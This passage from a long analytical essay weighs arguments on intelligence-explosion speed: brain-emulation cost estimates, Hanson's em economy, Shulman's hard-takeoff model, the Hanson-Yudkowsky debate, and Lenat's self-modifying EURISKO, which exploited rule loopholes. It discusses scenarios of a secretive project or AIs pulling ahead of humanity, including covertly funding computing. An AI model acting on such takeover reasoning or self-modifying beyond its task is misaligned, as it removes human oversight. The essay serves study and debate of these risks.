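| 4 | Individual neurons and their firing | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | The above, plus concentrations of chemicals | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
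| 8 | The above, plus proteins and the states of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

The figures come from multiplication. At level 5, the model divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments, each of which takes about 1,000 calculations per step, and at 10,000 steps per second the total is 10²² calculations per second. A tenfold error moves the date by only about five years, because computers were improving quickly. A project with a billion dollars instead of a million could start 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend, or 19 years earlier on the other trend.

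In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants seemed to settle on levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9. Level 6 would require ten million times as much processing power as level 4. The participants agreed that emulation at levels 4 to 6 would require scanning at a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

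Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species generic" emulation from an individual one. A generic emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn, but it doesn't have any particular person's memories. An individual emulation keeps most of the memories and skills of the person whose brain it copies, so only this kind would start out as a trained worker. A generic one might need an education first, as a child does, although it could perhaps finish it faster.

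The plan was to emulate worms or other simple animals first, then insects or snails, small mammals, large mammals, and humans. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately.

### Copies, speed and researcher-years

It takes more than two decades to raise and train a researcher. Once one trained brain runs as software, a second needs only another computer and the time to copy a file. The same software on faster hardware also thinks faster. The two effects multiply:

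researcher-years per calendar year = number of copies × speed relative to a human

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines emulations that run up to a thousand times as fast as people. At that speed, a thousand copies of a researcher would do a million researcher-years of work in one calendar year. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, puts the limit at about five times human speed, at which a thousand copies would do 5,000 researcher-years of work in the same time.

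Both totals assume that the copies can divide the work among themselves and never have to wait for anything outside the computer. But a thousand copies of one person might all want to try the same idea first. A laboratory test that takes a month would feel like 83 years to researchers running at a thousand times human speed, and like five months at five times human speed. If such tests take up a tenth of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinkers could finish it only ten times sooner. Software research would lose less time to waiting, though large test runs can also take weeks.

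### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson has worked out in more detail than anyone else what cheap copies would do to an economy. Employers today can hire only as many skilled workers as have been trained. With emulations, which he calls "ems", they could copy a worker whenever the wage exceeded the cost of running the copy. Competition would push wages down until ems earned just enough to keep themselves running. Copies of the same person would form "clans", and fast ems would rank above slow ones. Humans would retire and live on their investments, which would grow quickly.

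He thinks the whole economy might double every month. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quoted, he derived a similar figure from history. If the next change in the economy's growth rate resembled the last two, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, growth would speed up 60 to 250 times. The economy was then doubling about every 15 years, and he concluded that it would soon double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives a slower range of three weeks to three months. He added that if the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear signs and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

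Two earlier revolutions are very few cases from which to predict a third. The ability to copy emulations is the better reason to expect rapid growth, because it removes a limit that every economy so far has faced, the time it takes to raise people. The number of workers could then grow as fast as factories could make computers to run them.

In Hanson's future, the economy grows fast even if no single em becomes cleverer. Many firms run ems, improvements spread among them through trade, and no single project leads.

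### Shulman's hard takeoff

Carl Shulman, later a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that Hanson's assumptions implied a more sudden change than Hanson expected. In *Emulations Go Foom*, a November 2008 post, Hanson predicted that an emulation project would quite easily cut the cost of its software by several orders of magnitude, after which further savings would be hard to find. The project would start selling ems once they cost much less than the wages of some profession. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman (2008) argued that the project could by then run copies of its own engineers for less than it cost to hire anyone, and that the copies would already know the project's design.

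He described the process with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving emulations. The hardware base, *h*, is the amount of computing the project has. Efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it rises as *s* rises. The project then gains knowledge at the rate

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

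The pace of growth then depends on how *e* rises with *s*. If they rise in proportion, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If *e* rises only with the square root of *s*, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If *e* rises with the square of *s*, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and growth keeps speeding up until something else stops it.

Shulman wrote that ten times the hardware needed for steady doubling would bring "an immediate explosion". In his equation, more hardware speeds everything up proportionately but does not turn a slowing process into an accelerating one. Still, a project whose knowledge doubles every year would, with ten times the hardware, double it every five weeks.

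The initial jump in research labor may matter more than the growth curve that follows. Suppose 2,000 people need ten years to reduce emulation's hardware requirements enough to make it practical, which is 20,000 researcher-years. If a government then gives the project enough of the nation's computers to run two million copies at ordinary human speed, they will do another 20,000 researcher-years of work in less than four days. Even if most of that work is wasted, the project could make the remaining easy reductions in hardware requirements very quickly. A brain model will always need some hardware, so the reductions must eventually stop, but by then the project might have millions of researchers to work on other things, including AI.

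Shulman thought a government would probably seize any such project once it found out. If not, the project could pay for computers by selling music, books and games over the internet without revealing who had made them, or by making a private deal with a few billionaires.

Hanson replied that Shulman had made a basic economic mistake. When the project uses an em engineer itself, it gives up the rent an outsider would have paid, so the engineer's true cost is the same for both. If firms gained much by supplying themselves, conglomerates would usually beat specialised companies, but they usually don't. Another commenter, James Miller, added that a rival with good prospects could borrow as much as it needed to catch up.

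Shulman answered that the project would not be renting out its ems yet. Selling them would risk giving away the design, so the project would do better to keep the design secret and improve it first. In the meantime, money would buy more research for the project than for anyone else. This seems right as long as the secret holds, because rivals cannot hire ems that are not for sale, even with borrowed money. It is hard to say how long the secret would hold. Thousands of people would have worked on the project, and rivals who were only a few months behind would soon have ems of their own.

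How quickly emulations multiply also depends on which obstacle is overcome last. If it is computing power, the first emulations will be slow, expensive and few, and their number will grow as hardware gets cheaper. If it is knowledge of the brain, plenty of cheap hardware may already exist, and Shulman's two million copies would be possible at once. Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power and large scanning facilities were most likely to hold emulation back, which would support Hanson's view.

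### Beyond the human level

Where the work is mostly thinking, emulations might bring very fast technical change even if they were no more intelligent than people. An emulation that merely ran faster would have what Vinge called weak superhumanity. Unlike the sped-up dog in his example, human researchers make discoveries if they have enough time. A fast copy of a physicist could not solve a problem beyond every human mind, but at a thousand times human speed it could do a century of calculations in about five weeks. Speed alone would not be enough for Good's intelligence explosion, which needs minds that keep getting more intelligent.

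Chalmers makes this gap easy to see by splitting the argument for an explosion into three premises:

- there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human;
- it will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human;
- that will soon lead to AI as far above the cleverest human as the cleverest human is above a mouse.

The argument from emulation supports only the first. Chalmers also does not count extra speed as extra intelligence, so a faster emulation does not satisfy the second. According to the Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, he told the conference emulation was not a way to reach superintelligence because it yields only one human brain's worth of intelligence.

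He does describe how speed alone might lead to runaway acceleration. Suppose human-level designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own time, and run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, so an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. The laws of physics would eventually stop the series. The time needed to build new chip factories would probably stop it sooner, since construction does not speed up just because the designers think faster.

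J. Storrs Hall answered Chalmers in the same Foresight Institute article by arguing for emulation. He pointed out that human societies already do things no individual can, and proposed putting a thousand emulated brains in a box, linking them, and running them as fast as possible. He argued that science has grown exponentially for about 500 years, so people already know at least one way of organising minds that works. The emulated brains could also experiment with other arrangements.

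Hall has a strong case by Good's standard, which compares a machine with individuals. A thousand good researchers with years to think could outdo any individual at most intellectual work. But the scientific community also has laboratories, instrument makers and taxpayers, which the box lacks unless somebody outside supplies them. The world also has far more than a thousand scientists, so the box would have to be very fast to outdo all of them together.

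Copies of an emulation might work together better than ordinary colleagues do. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members sacrifice themselves for the group. He thinks such groups could be more capable and better coordinated, and for the same reason more dangerous. Such coordination would partly answer Yudkowsky's point that large groups of people combine their thinking badly.

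Making emulated minds better, rather than just more numerous, requires modifying the copies. Emulation's great advantage is that engineers can copy a brain without understanding it, but without that understanding they would not know which changes would improve it. They could proceed by trial and error, altering one copy, testing it, and going back to the original if it does worse. This would be far quicker in software than through breeding or surgery, though each trial might need a long stretch of simulated life to reveal whether the change had harmed the copy's judgement. Nobody can say how far this method would go, and it may be slower than having the emulated researchers write an AI from scratch.

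### Where emulation stood in 2025 and 2026

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the seventeen years since the roadmap and estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world worked directly on brain emulation.

The only complete wiring diagrams of nervous systems, called connectomes, come from small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped it about ten times. They have also mapped the entire brain of an adult female fruit fly and the whole central nervous system of a male. Several teams have scanned the brain of a larval zebrafish but are still correcting the reconstruction. In mammals, the largest detailed map covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain's volume, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample is also about a cubic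 millimetre, roughly 0.00007 per cent of a brain. Reviewers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

An emulation needs more than a map of connections. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry, so researchers also want recordings of living brains. Nobody had yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons simultaneously while distinguishing individual cells. The best figures were about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in *C. elegans*.

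Models built from these data reproduce some behaviour. Simulated worms move in simulated surroundings. A model of the whole fly brain correctly predicts how circuits for feeding and grooming respond, and zebrafish models reproduce some eye movements and reactions to a moving scene. Zanichelli and colleagues require an emulation to produce the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original. A language model trained on someone's diary would fail that test, however well it copied the style. None of the models they rated scored well on all their criteria.

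The most important ability that brain emulations lack for a fast Singularity is learning. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, most demonstrations keep the strengths of the synapses fixed. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories, so even a thousand copies running at any speed could not do one researcher's work for a year. How synapses change over hours and days is poorly understood, because microscopes that show them in enough detail destroy the tissue. Small errors in modeling these changes could matter a good deal, since sleep loss and common drugs have large effects on memory and mood.

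Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Newer methods should be much cheaper. The 2026 memo, whose rough calculations relied heavily on the AI model Claude, estimates that imaging a human brain with electron microscopes would cost around $100 billion. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue with a gel so that ordinary light can show its details, might reduce this to $4 billion if someone combined the best existing versions. A scan would then require about 16,000 microscopes running for a year.

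Running the emulation would also be expensive. The memo estimates that each one would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Even at five times human speed, an hour of thought would cost $4,000 to $16,000. The thousand copies in the earlier example would need 10 to 40 million chips and cost at least $175 billion a year. At those prices nobody would replace a human researcher with an emulation, so neither Hanson's economy nor Shulman's takeoff could begin.

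Chips may be far cheaper by the time anyone has a brain emulation to run on them. The memo quotes Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, as guessing that a convincing mouse emulation might cost about a billion dollars in the 2030s and a human one tens of billions by the late 2040s. These figures were optimistic and depended on someone first emulating a brain of under a million neurons. He allowed for ten times the cost, and for another 20 to 50 years in the human case. If hardware keeps improving until then, Shulman's condition that cheap computers be standing idle will be easier to meet than it looked in 2008.

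Sandberg and Bostrom thought people could attempt to emulate an invertebrate, *C. elegans*, at once. Its connectome was published in 1986, but no one has emulated it faithfully yet. This is weak evidence that emulation is impossible, because the field is tiny and poorly funded. It is better evidence that a map of the connections does not supply most of what an emulation needs.

### A fallback for hard software

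In his comment in the 1998 discussion, Bostrom treated emulation as a fallback that would be unnecessary if the software problem of AI were solved. He expected that, with powerful enough hardware, people would create AI fairly soon by methods such as neural networks and simulated evolution, perhaps in as little as a few years. If the software turned out to be very hard and uploading was feasible by then, the first superintelligences, of the weak kind, might be uploads. If uploading was not feasible either, the Singularity would have to wait until one of the two problems was solved.

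The others don't call emulation necessary either. In a post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson wrote that the next great speed-up would most likely come from AI, perhaps as emulations and perhaps in "more alien forms", although Econlib described him as believing that emulation was *the* path to the Singularity. Chalmers offers emulation as one of several arguments for expecting human-level AI. Sandberg and Bostrom listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation.

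Safety is a separate argument for emulation. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon presents joint work with Shulman suggesting that emulations might help people build safe AI, though she does not consider a world of emulations a stable end state. That would be a reason to want emulation first, which assumes that something else could come first instead. The 2026 memo disputes even this advantage because emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI.

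The memo also considers the reverse of the usual order, with human-level AI arriving before human emulation. It estimates that if such AI arrived tomorrow, emulating a human would still take about a year or more, because neurons in a dish need months to mature and the method needs testing on mice before anyone uses it on a person. In that case, a fast Singularity could be well under way before the first human emulation ran.

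## The case that progress needs a whole society

A seed AI or a brain emulation would replace one worker or a small team, but no worker or team makes most of the technology it uses. An engineer who designs a better chip relies on people who purify silicon, write design software, run power stations and teach physics. If progress comes from all these people together, replacing the engineer with a smarter machine speeds up only her part of it.

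A blog post, *socio economic preconditions* (2011), puts the average hunter-gatherer tribe at about 150 people and credits trade, markets and law enforcement with letting humans outgrow that limit. The explosive growth in world output came long after that, around the time of the Industrial Revolution, and did not require bigger human brains.

If progress needs a whole society, a seed AI might be unable to start alone, because anything so small lacks abilities it needs to keep improving. Or it might start but be unable to pull ahead, because it gets most of its improvements from the rest of the world, which soon gets hold of the AI's own improvements. *New report*, which announced Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on the intelligence explosion, lists as separate problems the "great open uncertainty" about the least that could set off an explosion, and whether an explosion would be "local", within a single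 project, or "global", across the whole economy.

### Sandberg's minimal group

In the 1998 discussion, Sandberg argued that as knowledge grows, nobody can keep up with all of it, so people specialise. New technologies often combine several specialisms, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of fields. Twenty fields make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, while 200 fields make 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. A project may therefore need specialists in many areas, which sets a minimum size for the group that can carry it out. A small group can hire the specialists it lacks, but doing so makes it larger. Sandberg thought the smallest group able to develop technology indefinitely was probably somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

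He did not say how he arrived at this range, but a rough calculation gives a similar number. Suppose modern technology rests on 10,000 specialisms, and each needs 20 practitioners to sustain it and train successors. That makes 200,000 experts. If one person in fifty can become an expert while the others raise children, grow food and do other work, the society needs ten million people, roughly the population of Sweden. These inputs are guesses. If all three are wrong by a factor of five in the same direction, the answer could be as low as 80,000 or as high as 1.25 billion.

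An AI would change some of these inputs much more than others. Software does not retire, so one good copy could preserve a specialism, and nobody has to raise or feed it. If a single program could learn all 10,000 specialisms, the group would need only that program and the machines that supply and run it. Combining fields would also be easier, because a system that knew both chemistry and programming could work out how to use them together without consulting another specialist.

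Somebody would still have to get the knowledge into the program. Much of it is in books, papers and code, but some exists only in the habits of people who do the work, such as a technician who can get good results from an unreliable machine. The AI would have to observe these people, hire them or rediscover what they know by trial and error. It would also need physical factories, even if it knew how they worked.

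Sandberg's minimum also applies to a group that develops technology without outside help. A seed AI in an ordinary laboratory could learn from textbooks even if their authors were dead, but it would need a working company to supply its chips. His argument is good evidence that a small AI would stall if the rest of the world disappeared, but much weaker evidence that it could not start while the rest of the world still exists.

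Sandberg used the argument mainly to claim that a small group would find it very hard to get far ahead of everybody else in all areas, because it would not have all the necessary knowledge. An AI that had mastered many fields would weaken this objection too, but only where it knew more than the best specialists or could work much faster than they could.

### Many small tools

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated these questions in blog posts in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, and later published both exchanges as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky wrote there that most critics objected to the "fast" part of his scenario, while Hanson objected to the "local" part. Hanson also expected very fast growth, as his forecasts for an economy of emulations show, but involving many firms at once.

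Hanson first argues from the makeup of intelligence, which he describes in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) as a large set of tools, none of them fully general. Most of the value of ordinary tools lies in the more specific ones, and he sees no reason for mental tools to be different. If he is right, making a mind much better means improving thousands of tools that each matter a little.

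Hanson supports this with the history of innovation. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total gain. Citations follow a similar pattern in every academic field, with the few most-cited papers receiving a relatively small share of the total. Citations are the weaker evidence because they measure what researchers notice, and a discovery can matter far more than its citation count indicates.

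Improving one part of a complicated thing also tends to do little for the whole. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* gives the example of a tractor, which can have thousands of parts that each rely on dozens of technologies. If one part accounts for 2 per cent of the tractor's cost, making that part free would save only 2 per cent.

In a 2010 post, Hanson argued that minds, like cities, work well because a great many details are right. The land around New York was worth an estimated $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because people expected to gain from dealing with others there. Yet nobody worries that a genius will discover the theory of cities, build a vastly better one and use the profits to take over the world. But a programmer can copy a software mind, change the copy and delete it if it works badly, which a planner can't do with a city. That makes bold redesigns more practical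 to try, although somebody still has to think of one that works.

Yudkowsky replied that people's many tools all come from a general ability that humans share and chimpanzees lack. He argued that people underestimate this ability because they cannot observe their own brains at work, so they credit their success to the knowledge and methods they can see. Farming and science changed how people used their brains but not the brain's design. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would be improving the ability that produces all its tools.

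If Hanson is right about tools, a seed AI would have trouble starting, because it would need a large collection of them, and trouble pulling ahead, because no single project could improve them all. If Yudkowsky is right, a project could start with the general part and use it to make the rest. But his reply depends on there being room for large improvements in the general part, and the difference between chimpanzees and humans does not show that there is much room above humans.

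### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson began the 2008 debate by imagining a company, UberTool Corp, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions improving them, keep the main results to itself, and use each better version to make the next, until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

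He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962, Engelbart proposed building a set of computer tools that would improve quickly because their makers used them in their own work. His team developed the mouse and a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it demonstrated both, along with video conferencing and email, to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart had chosen the most powerful invention of his century and understood it years before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed.

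Hanson doubted that a trip through time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart's team much. He argued that useful tools need a few big ideas and thousands of small ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. Engelbart's team was too small to supply those ideas.

Yudkowsky agreed that UberTool would fail. He argued that if a company creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 per cent more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5 per cent. Engelbart's tools also left most mental work untouched. A word processor makes it easier to move sentences around, but the writer still has to think of them. If typing is a tenth as much of the work as the word processor's inventor supposed, an expected gain of 20 per cent would be only 2 per cent.

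He drew a different conclusion for AI, because a tool that is itself a mind can take over work that the company used to get from outside. If half the progress is created inside, the 50 per cent gain amounts to 25 per cent overall, and if nine-tenths is, it amounts to 45 per cent. Each gain helps the AI take over more of the work, so the share created inside can keep rising.

But a human-level AI would at first be like one more good employee at UberTool, and the company would still get nearly everything from other people. Yudkowsky's arithmetic counts against his own scenario until the AI does a large share of the relevant work. How long that takes depends on how much work is relevant. A leading laboratory might already do a substantial share of it if AI can improve through software alone, but its share is tiny if AI also needs better chips, power stations and scientific instruments. Engelbart's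 failure is therefore a reason to doubt that a small project would pull ahead early, but it does not settle whether one could do so once machines had replaced most of its researchers and suppliers.

### Trade, leaks and secrets

A company that keeps to itself, as UberTool does, also gives up the advantages of trade. In his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky* (autarky means self-sufficiency), Hanson argues that futurists underestimate these advantages. He writes that people ship goods around the world, at what looks like extravagant cost, because specialists who work near one another are far better at improving what they make. He suspects that futurists imagine self-sufficient space colonies, factories and AI projects because humans evolved in self-sufficient tribes. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but groups that trade remain much more capable.

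Suppliers also gain when their customer does well, and rivals learn from its products, former employees and published designs. Hanson listed such leaks and mutual dependence among the factors that affect how far a winner gets ahead. The first successful form of life seems to have wiped out all others, but the first farmers and industrialists gained much smaller advantages. He thought this was mainly because information had become harder to contain. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's factors and added several of his own, including how fast a competitor can turn its output back into an input.

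They disagreed about how these factors would apply to AI. Yudkowsky described three ways a race to develop a technology could go:

- progress is smooth enough that nobody takes over, even if the competitors share nothing;
- one competitor takes over if they keep their work secret, but not if they share it;
- progress contains such large jumps, or is so hard to share, that one competitor can take over even if they try to cooperate.

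He thought nanotechnology, building products atom by atom, probably belonged in the middle group and AI in the last. AI projects had little in common in 2008, so one project might be unable to use an improvement to another's AI. Hanson replied that claiming a technology is far more winner-take-all than any before it requires a very good argument, and that he had not seen one.

Yudkowsky used an extreme case to explain why a small lead might matter. Suppose several countries have emulated researchers who think 10,000 times as fast as people, and factories that can build any new design immediately. The researchers do almost a year of thinking in fifty minutes. If one country finds a way to make its researchers think 50 per cent faster and keeps it secret for fifty minutes, they gain an extra half-year to find the next improvement. Yudkowsky did not expect this future, but used it to show that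 races become less stable as each competitor does more of its own research and manufacturing.

Hanson answered that more automation need not make groups more self-sufficient, because each could automate a different stage of production and ship the results to the others. Yudkowsky pointed out that an ordinary computer does most of its work itself rather than sending it to distant specialised processors, even though sending information is very cheap, but he added that this proved nothing. By 2026, people commonly sent demanding AI work to remote data centres full of specialised chips, which looks more like what Hanson described.

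A model that Sandberg sketched in 1998 helps to separate the effects of trade and secrecy. In an email headed *Re: Singularity or Holocaust?*, he gave each of *N* groups a level of technology, *Y*, which grows through the group's own work at rate *k*. Each group also gains from the technology of all the groups at rate *l* and pays a cost, *m*, for sharing:

d*Yₙ*/d*t* = *kYₙ* + *l*(Σ*Yᵢ* − *NmYₙ*)

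If sharing is free, the gap between any two groups grows at rate *k*. Sandberg concluded that differences would probably increase as information became cheaper to share. That is true of the absolute gap, but in the same model the leader's proportional advantage shrinks. If two groups start at 2 and 1, their own work adds 10 per cent a year, and *l* is 5 per cent, they reach about 86 and 78 after twenty years. The gap has grown from 1 to about 7, but the leader is only 9 per cent ahead.

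If the leader learns from the other group and shares nothing in return, its lead grows from double to triple over the same twenty years. A secretive AI project could do this, because it can read published research without publishing its own. Hanson's case for trade is strongest for goods, services and unpublished know-how, which an isolated project cannot get without giving something in return. Even then, the lead in this example grows slowly, because both groups' own work proceeds at the same rate. One project could leave everyone else behind within weeks, as Yudkowsky thought possible, only if its own work became far faster than theirs.

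### What separated humans from chimpanzees

According to Hanson's summary, *Debating Yudkowsky*, the motion of the 2011 debate was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Twenty fewer people took a side the second time, so the debate seems mostly to have made its audience less sure.

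Yudkowsky cited humans' dominance over chimpanzees as evidence that a better brain design can be enormously powerful. Hanson replied that the main human advantage was accumulated culture, which he thinks does little good until there is enough of it. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wider travels gave people more use for it. He added that science also needed no change in the brain. People had probably tried similar things many times, but too few of them were in contact for it to work.

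He also observed that whatever first set humans apart made the population they could support grow faster, rather than immediately making it larger. Farming and industry also sped up this growth. He inferred that all these changes improved how innovations spread. If so, a single clever ape would have gained little from the first change, because the advantage depended on having a population through which innovations could spread.

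A reader's comment on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) uses this explanation to argue against Hanson. Suppose the best publicly known AIs are like chimpanzees, and one team secretly makes some that are like humans. Only that team would have machines able to build up a culture, and it could run them on cheap computers. A threshold that explains why culture did so much for humans would also help the first project to cross it. The argument would fail if the older AIs could already learn from human culture, because every project would then have crossed the threshold.

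The effect of a lead also depends on who can copy the leader. Hanson noted that late adopters of farming and industry still gained a great deal, but that chimpanzees could not copy humans. Rival AI projects might be able to copy a better design, but people could not install it in their own brains. Yudkowsky had similarly written in 2008 that AIs might trade improvements among themselves and leave humanity out. AIs as a group could therefore pull ahead of people even if, as Hanson argued, no single project pulled ahead of the others.

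### Chollet and Chiang

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a broader case for the role of society in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that intelligence always depends on a particular situation, and that a brain is only one part of it. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities. He says most of what people call their intelligence lies outside their heads, in language, books, tools and institutions.

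Chollet also notes that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than its own. If civilisation eventually builds superhuman AI, he expects each system to contribute to the next as people do now, without any one system taking over the process.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar conclusion in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, published in *The New Yorker* in 2021. He thinks recursive self-improvement makes sense for human civilisation as a whole, because people use earlier inventions to make new ones, but he sees no good reason to expect it of an individual mind. He also doubts that a few human-level AIs would be enough. Only one person in several thousand can earn a doctorate in physics, so engineers might have to create several thousand human-equivalent AIs to get one physicist. To match humanity's inventiveness,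 they might need almost as many AIs as there are people in the world.

An obvious reply is that an AI can read. The children in Chollet's example show that a brain needs an education, but not that a living society of its own kind must provide it. People have written down a large part of what they know, and a program that learns from it starts with much of the culture he considers essential. It would still lack unwritten skills and feedback from experiments, and would depend on people and equipment for these, though a laboratory could supply much of both.

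The billions of people who have failed to build a superhuman general intelligence are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. None of them could inspect their own neurons, rewrite them, or test a change on a spare copy, so their failure is little evidence about a program that can do all three. Civilisation has not built a superhuman general intelligence either, so its record so far is no better than theirs. Chollet is right that nobody has seen a mind redesign itself alone. The small-seed view therefore has no direct precedent, but that falls well short of evidence that it cannot happen.

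The strongest objection to Chiang's numbers is that AIs can be copied. If engineers had to create several thousand AIs to get one physicist, they could then delete the rest and make as many copies of the physicist as their computers allowed. Copies would tend to have the same ideas, so the engineers might need many AIs trained in different ways, but a few thousand kinds of researcher is still far fewer than eight billion people.

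These replies weaken the claim that a seed AI could not start, provided it has access to a library and a well-equipped laboratory. They do less to weaken the claim that it could not pull ahead, because everyone else can read the same library and rival projects can copy their AIs too. To pull ahead, a project needs something its rivals lack, such as a better design, many more computers or a secret it can keep.

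### When the society is a state

If a takeoff needs a group at least the size of a small nation, it could not happen in a basement, but a single government could still control it, because a large country already contains a group of that size. Another reader of the 2011 debate argued that Hanson's objections do not apply to a state that has a large share of the world's researchers and can keep secrets. According to this reader, Hanson believed that governments would not notice in time that AI or brain emulation was about to transform the world, and he considered the Manhattan Project a wartime anomaly. The reader replied that a four-year lead, like the one between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests, would be a very long time in an intelligence explosion.

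Sandberg had used the same history to argue the opposite in 1998. The United States had the bomb first and still could not control its development elsewhere, so he doubted that AI or nanotechnology would give its first owner power over everyone else. But the advantage of a four-year lead depends on how fast abilities grow. If rivals follow the leader's path four years behind and abilities double every two years, the leader is four times as capable as they are, a gap they might close by pooling their work. If abilities double every month, the leader is about 280 trillion times as capable, and pooling their work would not be enough.

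## Is general intelligence a few insights or a large stock of knowledge?

Yudkowsky thinks people's many mental tools all come from one general ability, while Hanson thinks intelligence is mostly the tools themselves. If general intelligence depends on a few insights, someone who had them could write a compact program that became good at many unrelated tasks after learning from very little human material. If it is mostly a large stock of knowledge, no such program is possible, and an AI's abilities should grow with the knowledge and computing power put into it.

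A program could also be short and still need a large stock of knowledge, which it might collect for itself. The speed of a takeoff would then depend on how easily it could get that knowledge and the computers it needed. So how much human material the program learns from and how much computing it needs matter as well as its length.

### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote two early programs relevant to this question. The first, AM, looked for mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of code. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in code that recognises a set of sets gave AM code that recognises a list of lists. In a 1983 paper, *EURISKO*, Lenat attributed AM's success to a fortunate match between mathematics and LISP, the programming language he used. LISP can express common mathematical ideas in a line or two, so a small change often produced another useful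 idea. As AM's definitions grew to half a page, far fewer changes produced useful ideas.

AM also needed new heuristics, or rules of thumb about which changes to try, and Lenat wrote EURISKO to find them. At first he let heuristics alter one another, just as AM had altered concepts. The results were terrible, because many heuristics contained more than a page of code and a small change usually broke them. He then split each heuristic into many short, labeled fields. Once the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to three, alterations often produced working heuristics.

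EURISKO could change its concepts, its heuristics (including those it used to find other heuristics), and the kinds of field they contained. It could also change some of its own code. In places it replaced an equality test with a faster one, which occasionally helped but more often caused a bug. Lenat also let EURISKO change its main control loop, but those changes always caused bugs. EURISKO was therefore much better at improving its rules than at improving the code that applied them.

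EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller, a science-fiction game in which tournament players design fleets of warships under long, complicated rules. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, Lenat had never played the game before he entered the 1981 tournament. By then, EURISKO had simulated battles for about 1,300 hours of computer time. Most entrants brought around 20 large ships with enormous guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 EURISKO won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg write in an Alignment Forum encyclopedia entry that the organisers then told Lenat they would cancel the contest if he entered a third time.

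These wins show that a program can beat experienced players without learning from them, at least where the rules are complete and a computer can simulate the results. They are weaker evidence of self-improvement, because Lenat reviewed the output about every 12 hours of machine time, deleting bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit. He also described EURISKO's discoveries as loopholes rather than insights into naval warfare. Under the 1981 rules, for example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

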